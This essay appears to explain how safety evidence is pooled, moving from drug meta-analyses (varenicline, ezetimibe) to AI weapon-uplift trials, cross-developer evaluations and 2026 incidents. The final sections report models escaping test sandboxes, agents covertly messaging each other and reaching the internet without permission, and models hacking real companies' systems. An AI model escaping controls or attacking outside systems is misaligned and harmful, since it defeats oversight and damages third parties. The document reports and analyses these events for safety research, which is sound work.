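The excess of events also seems to have continued after treatment ended, which fits chance or uneven dropout better than a direct effect of the drug. About 2 of the 4.7 extra events per 1,000 came after the shorter window had closed, when the drug should have been gone for weeks. The FDA notes in its draft guidance on safety meta-analyses that a fall in events after treatment ends can support a causal effect.

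But the shorter window also left fewer events, 52 instead of 79. Even if the odds ratio had stayed at 1.72, the p-value with so few events would have been about 0.06, no longer significant. Prochaska and Hilton wrote that their analysis had high power, but I estimate from their confidence interval that it had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.72. Singh and Loke (2012) made the same complaint about power in a letter, *Flaws in analysis lead to misleading conclusions about varenicline’s safety*, and pointed out that all the reported measures showed an excess of events on varenicline.

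*How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* compares the two papers' conclusions as a lesson in reading such results. One paper raised "safety concerns" and the other found "no significant increase", but their Peto confidence intervals were nearly the same, at 1.09 to 2.71 and 0.90 to 2.76.

Prochaska and Hilton also blamed Peto's method for exaggerating the risk. Their example was a trial with one event among 394 people on varenicline and none among 199 on placebo. Peto's method gives an odds ratio of 4.50 for this trial, but they wrote that the relative risk was only 1.52.

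This comparison is less damaging than it looks. Nobody on placebo had an event, so the relative risk would be infinite without a correction. The software produced the figure of 1.52 by adding half an event to each cell. The trial also hardly affects the pooled result, because it supplies only about 2% of the statistical weight. Singh's team had also tried the Mantel–Haenszel method without a correction and got 1.77 (1.09 to 2.88), so Peto's method did not create their result.

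### EAGLES

In 2011 the FDA strengthened varenicline's label to warn of a possible risk for smokers with cardiovascular disease. The best later test came from EAGLES, a trial that American and European regulators requested because of concern about psychiatric side effects. They then had the protocol amended to cover cardiovascular safety too. *Cardiovascular Safety of Varenicline, Bupropion, and Nicotine Patch in Smokers* (Benowitz, Pipe and colleagues, 2018) reports on 8,058 people who took varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo for 12 weeks. Investigators followed them for another 12 weeks, and 4,595 of them for 28 weeks more. A blinded committee adjudicated the cardiovascular events.

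| People with events | Varenicline (2,016) | Bupropion (2,006) | Patch (2,022) | Placebo (2,014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, during treatment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, to the end of the study | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Broader set, during treatment plus 30 days | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Broader set, to the end of the study | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12 |

The broader set adds unstable angina and procedures to open or repair blood vessels. Varenicline users had fewer events than placebo users in every row. The hazard ratio for the main outcome in the first row was 0.29 (0.05 to 1.68).

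EAGLES was large for a smoking-cessation trial, but that hazard ratio comes from only five events. With those events split one to four, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.5 for the ratio. The last row has the most events. Its ratio is about 0.83, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.92, which still includes Singh's estimate of 1.72. EAGLES also excluded people who had had serious heart trouble in the previous two months, and three of its nine authors worked for Pfizer.

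Benowitz and colleagues argue that any increase they missed would be small in absolute terms, and that seems right. At the upper limit of 1.92, varenicline would cause about 5 or 6 extra events per 1,000 people over up to a year of follow-up. Adding EAGLES's events during treatment and the next 30 days, including irregular heartbeats and heart failure, to Prochaska and Hilton's pool gives a rough combined estimate. The Peto odds ratio falls from 1.58 to about 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.0.

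Observational studies have given conflicting results. Benowitz and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which people had 34% more hospital admissions and emergency visits for cardiovascular problems while taking varenicline than afterwards. An Australian study, *Comparison of Cardiovascular Safety for Smoking Cessation Pharmacotherapies in a Population-Based Cohort*, compared people starting varenicline with people starting nicotine patches and found a hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events of 0.87 (0.72 to 1.07). It also found 69% fewer deaths from any cause on varenicline. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain such a large difference in deaths. The patch users were probably sicker to begin with, which may also have made the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events too favourable to varenicline.

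I think the alarm has faded although no one has fully refuted it. Most smokers don't need to settle the question to decide whether to take varenicline. In the last four weeks of treatment in EAGLES, 33.5% of people on varenicline stayed off cigarettes, compared with 12.5% on placebo. That is 210 more people per 1,000, though some would have relapsed later.

### Ezetimibe and cancer

Doctors often prescribe ezetimibe with a statin, another kind of cholesterol drug. The SEAS trial assigned 1,873 people with a narrowed heart valve to either ezetimibe plus the statin simvastatin or placebo, and followed them for about four years. The combination group had 101 new cancers and the placebo group had 65, a hazard ratio of 1.55 (1.13 to 2.12). Suspicion fell on ezetimibe because large meta-analyses had already found that statins do not cause cancer.

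Two much larger trials of the same combination were already running. SHARP, in people with kidney disease, compared it with placebo, and IMPROVE-IT, in people with recent heart trouble, compared it with simvastatin alone. Oxford University's Clinical Trial Service Unit proposed testing the SEAS result on their combined cancer data, according to CTSU's *Independent analyses of the SEAS, SHARP and IMPROVE-IT studies of ezetimibe* (2008). Richard Peto, whose method Singh had used for varenicline, led the analysis. Peto and colleagues (2008), in *Analyses of cancer data from three ezetimibe trials*, called SEAS "hypothesis-generating" and used the other two trials, with over 20,000 patients, to test the hypothesis:

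| | Ezetimibe | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS, new cancers | 101 | 65 | 1.55 (1.13 to 2.12) |
| SHARP and IMPROVE-IT, new cancers | 313 | 326 | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12) |
| SHARP and IMPROVE-IT, cancer deaths | 97 | 72 | 1.34 (p = 0.07) |

The result for new cancers was about as clear as such a test can produce. The two trials recorded nearly four times as many cancers as SEAS, and the upper end of their confidence interval was just below the lower end of the SEAS interval.

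The cancer deaths were more troubling. CancerNetwork reported that Thomas Fleming, the statistician who co-developed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, drew attention to the 34% excess in an editorial and called the use of interim data problematic. SEAS had found more cancer deaths as well as more cancers, so nobody could dismiss this comparison as one that critics had picked afterwards.

Using unfinished trials has other drawbacks. A cancer that a drug causes may take many years to appear, but patients had been in SHARP for an average of 2.7 years and in IMPROVE-IT for one. The FDA says short trials may be unsuitable for studying such harms. Peto and colleagues replied in part that the risk ratio did not rise with longer follow-up. Releasing interim results can also damage a trial, because participants may quit and doctors who know the results may look harder for cancer.

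The Oxford unit was also running SHARP, and a congressional committee raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In a reply to letters about the analysis, Collins and Peto (2009) referred readers to the unit's answer to Congress and said that continuing both trials would provide more evidence on safety.

SHARP finished with 9,270 participants and a median follow-up of 4.9 years, and IMPROVE-IT with 18,144 participants and a median of six years. *The safety and efficacy of Ezetimibe Plus Statins on ASVD* reports that neither trial found more cancer among patients taking ezetimibe. If regulators had stopped both trials in 2008 because of SEAS, the question of whether ezetimibe raises cancer risk would probably have remained unresolved.

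### Testing a signal on new data

A split as uneven as 101 to 65 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trials. But SEAS was not set up to study cancer, and its investigators recorded many kinds of adverse event. If a harmless drug is compared with placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will differ this much is about one in eight, and with 100 outcomes it is about one in two. People notice the outcome that differs most, so the data that made them notice it tend to exaggerate the drug's effect on it.

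Pooling the first trial with later ones carries that exaggeration into the result. Suppose the only later evidence on ezetimibe had been one trial with as much information as SEAS, and it had found exactly no difference. Pooling the two would give a ratio of 1.24 and a p-value of about 0.05. A reader might take this as borderline confirmation, although the new trial found no difference. SHARP and IMPROVE-IT were large enough to prevent this, and adding SEAS to them gives a ratio of 1.06 (0.92 to 1.21).

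The FDA warns that p-values and confidence intervals are hard to interpret when a pooled analysis includes the trial that prompted it. It asks analysts who include that trial to show the result with and without it. This is why the rofecoxib trials other than VIGOR, and the rosiglitazone trials other than DREAM and ADOPT, deserved separate analysis. Singh's varenicline pool had the same weakness. In 2006, FDA reviewers had noted a possible excess of cardiac events in the early trials, and the pool included those trials. EAGLES provided new evidence, but too little.

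### How regulators weigh a pooled result

Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety Meta-Analyses* (2018) reports that the FDA issued its guidance on meta-analyses of drug safety in November 2018, three years late, and describes a three-tier hierarchy for ranking such studies. In March 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", so it shows how the agency thinks but doesn't bind the agency or anyone else.

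Its most useful advice is to prefer a few good trials to many poor ones, and to put reducing bias ahead of gaining precision, because analysts can calculate how imprecise a result is but usually can't measure its bias. The FDA gives the example of a drug that discolours urine. Even in a blinded trial, doctors would test patients on the drug more often and so diagnose more kidney disease. Using outcomes that are hard to miss or misjudge, such as death or a heart attack, reduces this bias.

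Singh's pool falls short of these standards. Only one of its trials had adjudicated cardiovascular events, and the outcome included softer diagnoses such as angina. When the team counted only heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, five trials had data, and the odds ratio was 1.80 with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 3.91. The FDA also wants analysts to make their protocol public before they select trials, but Singh's team offered theirs on request.

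The agency gives more weight to large estimated risks, because a modest bias is less likely to explain them, and advises caution with significance levels. It also considers whether the harm is biologically plausible and what other treatments patients have. By this reasoning, a 72% increase with a confidence interval starting at 9% justifies another trial more readily than withdrawing the drug. Singh's team had called for withdrawal in press interviews.

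An international group convened by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) had addressed similar questions two years earlier. CIOMS's *Evidence Synthesis and Meta-Analysis* (2016) notes that most earlier guidance dealt with benefits, which trials measure in similar, planned ways, whereas data on harms are inevitably unplanned. According to CIOMS's *Working groups*, the group also took up two problems that statistical advice alone can't solve. One was access to unpublished studies held by companies and regulators. The other was how to combine trials with observational studies, a topic the FDA's draft leaves out.

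## AI uplift trials: small randomized studies that might be pooled

Uplift trials randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI model and compare how well the two groups do. Unlike most safety evaluations of AI models, they have human participants and a control arm. The trials most directly relevant to serious harm test whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work or planning that could contribute to a weapon. These trials tend to be small, and many of their results are too imprecise to be very informative alone, so pooling them is an obvious idea.

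### A laboratory trial of 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a model that can answer an expert's questions may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work in biology, in the largest public trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which were safe stand-ins for the steps of producing a virus. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest LLMs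 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. Staff gave no technical help, and assessors did not know which group each result came from.

The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people managed it with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The published ratios and risk differences imply these counts for each task:

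| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary skill | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core task A | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core task B | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core task C | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Final measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

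People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Core task A came closest, at p = 0.059. That test was one-sided (it tested only for a benefit of AI), and a two-sided test, as is usual in drug trials, would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant (p = 0.025, also one-sided), but that analysis drops people after randomization, much as Merck's on-treatment counts did.

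Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. The team also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. These 21 comparisons are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely repeat each other.

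The tasks were much harder than the team had expected. It had planned for 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, which is roughly what four pooled trials of this size would provide.

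### Pooling five tasks within one trial

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks, much as a meta-analysis combines trials. An analyst could estimate AI's effect on each task separately, which leaves very wide intervals, or assume that AI has the same effect on every task and calculate one average. The team chose a compromise called partial pooling. It assumes that the effects differ but resemble one another, so it pulls each task's estimate towards the average:

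adjusted estimate = (task's estimate × its weight + average × weight of the average) ÷ sum of the two weights

A simplified version shows how this works. The counts above give odds ratios of 1.30, 1.79, 0.82, 1.65 and 1.65 for the five tasks, with an average of about 1.4. The calculation uses the logarithms of these ratios and weights the tasks as a meta-analysis weights trials. The weight of the average is 1 divided by the variance of the true effects between tasks, or 11.1 if that variance is 0.09. Core task B has a log odds ratio of −0.20 and a weight of 5.4, and the average has a log odds ratio of 0.33. The weighted mean of the two is 0.16, which gives task B an adjusted odds ratio of 1.17 instead of 0.82. Core task A has a more precise estimate, so it moves a smaller part of the way toward the average, from 1.79 to 1.55.

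The team actually used a Bayesian model. They started from weak assumptions about which effects are plausible and updated them with the data. They also estimated the variance between tasks instead of assuming it, and accounted for people who are good at one task often being good at the others.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated that the success rate was 1.32 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" new task resembling these five, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.

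The interval for a typical task ranges from AI reducing success by a quarter to more than doubling it, so it includes no effect. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all and only about a 2.5% probability that the typical effect exceeds 2.62-fold. If 6.6% of novices succeed at the core tasks without AI, the interval corresponds to between about 5% and 16% succeeding with it.

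The raw ratio for the core tasks, 0.79, favours the internet arm, but the statistical model favours AI. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so the raw ratio contains little information and the statistical model relies heavily on results from the individual tasks. This is sensible if AI helps about equally with each task. But Hong and colleagues found that the AI models gave participants usable instructions for core task A and often gave wrong answers on core task B, so the effects may differ a lot. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much they differ, and the upper limit of 2.62 depends partly on the starting assumptions. That limit also applies only to novices with brief training and mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

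### The other trials

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, randomly assigned five employees to use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Three people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one without. After two attempts, four with AI and three without had completed it, and a final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three with AI and two without. The ratio of success rates is 3.0, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the endpoint. The number of successes would have had to differ by at least four between the groups to reach p < 0.05. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

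Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical testing makes little sense for uplift trials because people vary too much. They think investigators should instead describe in detail how people use the AI. Such descriptions are useful. For example, this team noticed that an earlier version of the AI told people to press a red button that did not exist. But the team also published every participant's result, which makes its trial easier to pool than many larger ones.

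*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a computer-based study. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). The study was only partly randomized, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The AI models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

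AI developers have run trials too. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report Amazon's trial of an unreleased model and compare it with earlier trials. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon had 527 "red teams" of non-experts playing attackers write plans with or without the model, and experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written with it. Amazon counted an increase in scores as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the increase for radiological plans met both conditions. The company then retrained the model and added filters, and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the threshold.

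One group in Amazon's trial wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

The details of the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials in the table below come mainly from Gupta and colleagues' comparison. A dash marks a detail missing from that comparison.

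| Trial and sponsor | Sample | Comparator | Endpoint | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet | Viability of written plans | Unnamed, from summer 2023 | No significant uplift (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Text-based tasks | GPT-4 and a research version | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | – | – | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
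| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory | 8 people | – | Laboratory work | Claude, version not given | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per arm | – | Weapon acquisition | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.53-fold, 1.70-fold |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, Los Alamos | 10 people | Internet | Completing a laboratory procedure | o1 | 3 v 1 on first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 people | Internet | Accuracy on biology questions and tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16-fold (2.63 to 6.87) |
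| Hong and colleagues, Active Site | 153 people | Internet | Completing three core tasks | Mid-2025 models from three developers | 5.2% v 6.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | 527 teams | Internet | Expert scores for written plans | Unnamed, unreleased | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

Outside groups ran several of these trials, which they can do without a developer's permission if the model is on sale. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund Active Site's trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, though it had no authority over the design.

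Small uplift trials continue in other fields. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a significant benefit from AI when people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers. All five participants were coauthors of the study and knew when they were using AI.

### Would a pooled result mean anything?

Nobody seems to have published a statistical pooling of uplift trials, and the existing comparisons are tables. An analyst who wanted to pool the trials would have to go back to the original reports, because the comparisons can be inconsistent even about basic facts. For example, Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 evaluations had no control groups, but list both as controlled trials in their table.

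The precision-weighted average of Active Site's 1.42 and Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is 2.8, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1. But that average lies above Active Site's entire interval, and I-squared is 86%. The average also has no clear meaning, because one study measured success at laboratory tasks and the other measured correct answers.

The Active Site and Los Alamos trials are a better match because both counted people who completed laboratory work. Peto's method gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.2 (0.4 to 3.8) using first attempts at Los Alamos, and 1.0 (0.3 to 3.3) if two attempts are allowed. These estimates are only rough because successes were common at Los Alamos. The ten people there account for nearly a quarter of the weight in a pool of 163, because so few people in the larger Active Site trial completed the core tasks.

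Ratios also depend on how hard the task is. In Active Site's trial, 78% of the internet arm mastered the preliminary skill, so AI could not have raised the success rate by more than 1.3-fold even if everyone using it had succeeded. On the final measurement, where 7% succeeded without AI, the ratio could have been as high as 15. Odds ratios avoid this ceiling but are harder to translate into numbers of people.

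These endpoints are all proxies for harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found 5-fold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The link between a trial result and real harm is therefore a forecast, and pooling more trials would not improve it.

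The treatment also changes from one AI trial to the next. Rofecoxib was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999, so each new trial could sharpen the estimate of one fixed effect. The models in the table date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger models than any it names have since appeared. A cumulative meta-analysis of these trials could give an increasingly precise estimate of an outdated average. If models are getting more helpful, that average would also understate the current risk.

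The models used in a trial can change while it is running. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigator who said that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, although its name had not changed.

People are also learning to use AI better, so the same model might give more uplift in a later trial. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests there is plenty of room to improve. Training might help, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, suggests offering it to both arms. But four hours of training may not be enough. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at core task A.

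Finally, some results never become public. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 investigators about 16 uplift studies, not all of them about weapons. Nine were published, four were under review, and the investigators did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. Results that show large uplift raise more of both concerns, so a pool of published trials may understate the risk.

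### What common rules could repair

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a group of organisations build a shared library of tasks. If several trials used the same task and the same definition of success, an analyst could pool them using only the number of people and successes in each arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI, since easier tasks leave little room for uplift. Active Site's experience suggests a risk that almost nobody will be able to do such tasks with AI either. Counting intermediate steps would help with both problems. Shared tasks would still cover only some of the ways someone could cause harm, and finding no uplift on one task would not rule it out on another.

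A common control condition would make the ratios comparable. The usual control is internet access only, but this is becoming artificial as AI spreads into search engines. Active Site and Zhang's team both had to keep AI search summaries out of their control arms. Comparing each new model with the previous one would be more realistic but could hide a gradual rise in success rates. If each of four successive models gave 1.3 times the success rate of the one before, no single trial would look alarming, but the total increase would be 2.9-fold. Trials could include both an internet-only arm and an arm with a fixed older model, so that analysts could link results across generations. Developers would then have to keep old versions available unchanged. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also want versions to stay unchanged during a single trial.

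Registration would show which trials exist, including unpublished ones. Paskov and colleagues mention it only in passing, but the drug cases suggest that it matters as much as shared tasks. When the FDA pooled the adult antidepressant trials, it could check each company's list against the agency's own files. Registration also shows when plans change. Active Site lowered the success threshold for one task after its trial had ended. Readers can judge whether the change was reasonable because Active Site had registered its plans and made the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

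Security is a weaker reason for withholding the number of successes in each arm than for withholding the tasks, because an attacker could learn almost nothing from the numbers about how to succeed. An analyst could also learn little from them without a description of the task, so Paskov and colleagues' interviewees propose giving trusted reviewers more detail than the public. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals, and work with government institutes to make models comparable.

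Stricter statistical standards would increase the need for pooling. One of the 33 guidelines proposed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) would lower the significance threshold for new causal claims from 0.05 to 0.005. That would reduce false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more people for the same power. Detecting a doubling from Active Site's 6.6% would then take about 540 people per arm.

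The models would still change under these rules, so the most useful pool would probably come from several groups running the same trial at the same time on the same model versions, as hospitals do in a multicentre drug trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a consortium for large experiments of this kind. It would have to work quickly. When Hong and colleagues published their results, six months after the last session, the developers had already released newer models.

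## Combining evaluation results from several AI developers

Unlike uplift trials, most safety evaluations of AI models have no human participants. Testers put a model through set scenarios and count how often it does something dangerous. Each attempt at a scenario is an evaluation run. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and a single developer can easily miss a behaviour that appears once in several thousand runs.

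Nobody seems to have pooled evaluation results across AI developers the way the FDA pooled the antidepressant trials. But developers have tested each other's models, researchers have built shared formats for results, and in 2026 four companies disclosed similar incidents within about two months.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

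The Claude models matched or slightly outperformed OpenAI's best models at keeping secrets when instructed to. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

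These results can't be pooled into one rate, and OpenAI warned against treating them as like-for-like comparisons. For one test, its staff had written conversations that exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that these conversations didn't test. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak scenario Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for them.

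The two companies' models also differed in how often they answered. On tests of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors. The ranking of two models can depend on whether errors are counted per question asked or per question answered. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 36 of the other 90 wrong. The first has the lower error rate per question asked (15% against 36%) but the higher rate per question answered (50% against 40%). Anyone pooling such results would need to choose the measure in advance.

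eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature". The two companies' tests of each other's models still helped check for each company's blind spots, since Anthropic ran scenarios that OpenAI had not thought to include.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can give several developers' models the same test, but they have found this harder than it sounds. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and the use of several languages. Small differences in how they ran the tests affected the results, even though all three tested the same model.

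The UK AI Security Institute has the broadest experience, having tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published a report on trends. In every system it tested, it found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. No single developer could have made this industry-wide finding. But the report does not list the runs and events for each model, so outsiders can't combine its results with anyone else's.

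An institute's results can also differ from a developer's own. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software engineering test that CAISI had created, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The test was new to the model, so Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers, even by accident.

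### Shared formats and missing details

A drug meta-analysis needs four numbers from each trial. A pool of AI evaluations needs little more than the number of runs and events for each model, plus enough detail to tell whether two tests were the same.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public repository for evaluation results. By May 2026 the repository held over 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and a link to the individual answers. A developer can therefore contribute totals alone or include individual answers, the equivalent of individual participant data in a drug trial.

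Results for LLaMA 65B show why such details are needed. Different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model on the same benchmark because they had used different software. Yet 98% of the results in the repository don't identify the service that ran the model.

Batzner and colleagues also reran some published tests and compared the answers one by one. In one case, the official record contained blank answers that had scored zero, while the rerun produced real ones. Blank answers make a model look weak on a test of ability, but would make it look safe on a test of whether it gives harmful help.

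Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used the repository to check how well organisations report their results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Developers' own reports left out the most. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and developers supplied none.

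These collections consist mostly of tests of ability. Developers publish their tests for dangerous capabilities mainly in model reports, which accompany new models. The STREAM standard lists 28 things such a report should include about its chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, a report that falls short on any of them does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the evaluation properly (*STREAM (ChemBio)*).

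Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen partly for being among the most detailed available. The developers had written them before STREAM existed, so could not have aimed to meet it. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, which included a full account of how the testers had prompted the model and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

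All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but differences in reporting and question format make the results hard to pool. Gemini's report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. The question format mattered even more, because OpenAI's easier version hid an improvement between models. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the test's makers later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

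### Similar incidents at four developers

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In such tests, a model usually has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information.

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found it | When it became public | Runs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
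| OpenAI | July 2026, with early signs in May | Security alert on July 19 | July 21 | – |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April 2026 onwards | Review of past tests, begun on July 23 | July 30 | 141,006 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | While collecting records for an outside investigation in August | September 9 | About 481 million, in a wider search afterwards |
| Meta | – | – | August 5 | – |
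| Google | May 2026 | – | September, when Google confirmed a press report | – |

A dash marks information missing from the accounts used here. Of the four developers, only Anthropic has a readily available total for the number of runs reviewed.

OpenAI's models deliberately got around the controls meant to keep them offline, then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warning signs that came much earlier. In late May, while OpenAI was training new research models, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

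OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review tests in which Claude might have been able to get online, and Anthropic found three incidents within a day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment.

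Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes that incident to the testing partner's configuration error.

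Three of the four developers therefore had trouble with environments from the same supplier. Pooled records could reveal this kind of pattern if they named the supplier of each test. The incidents show that several companies' models will attack real targets when a test environment leaves them reachable, but they are not independent evidence about the models, because that access had a common source.

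Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's incident, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown weakness to reach the internet. A count of "models that entered outside systems" would combine both kinds of incident. Analysts would need common event definitions, as the FDA did for suicidality, and someone other than the developer to apply them.

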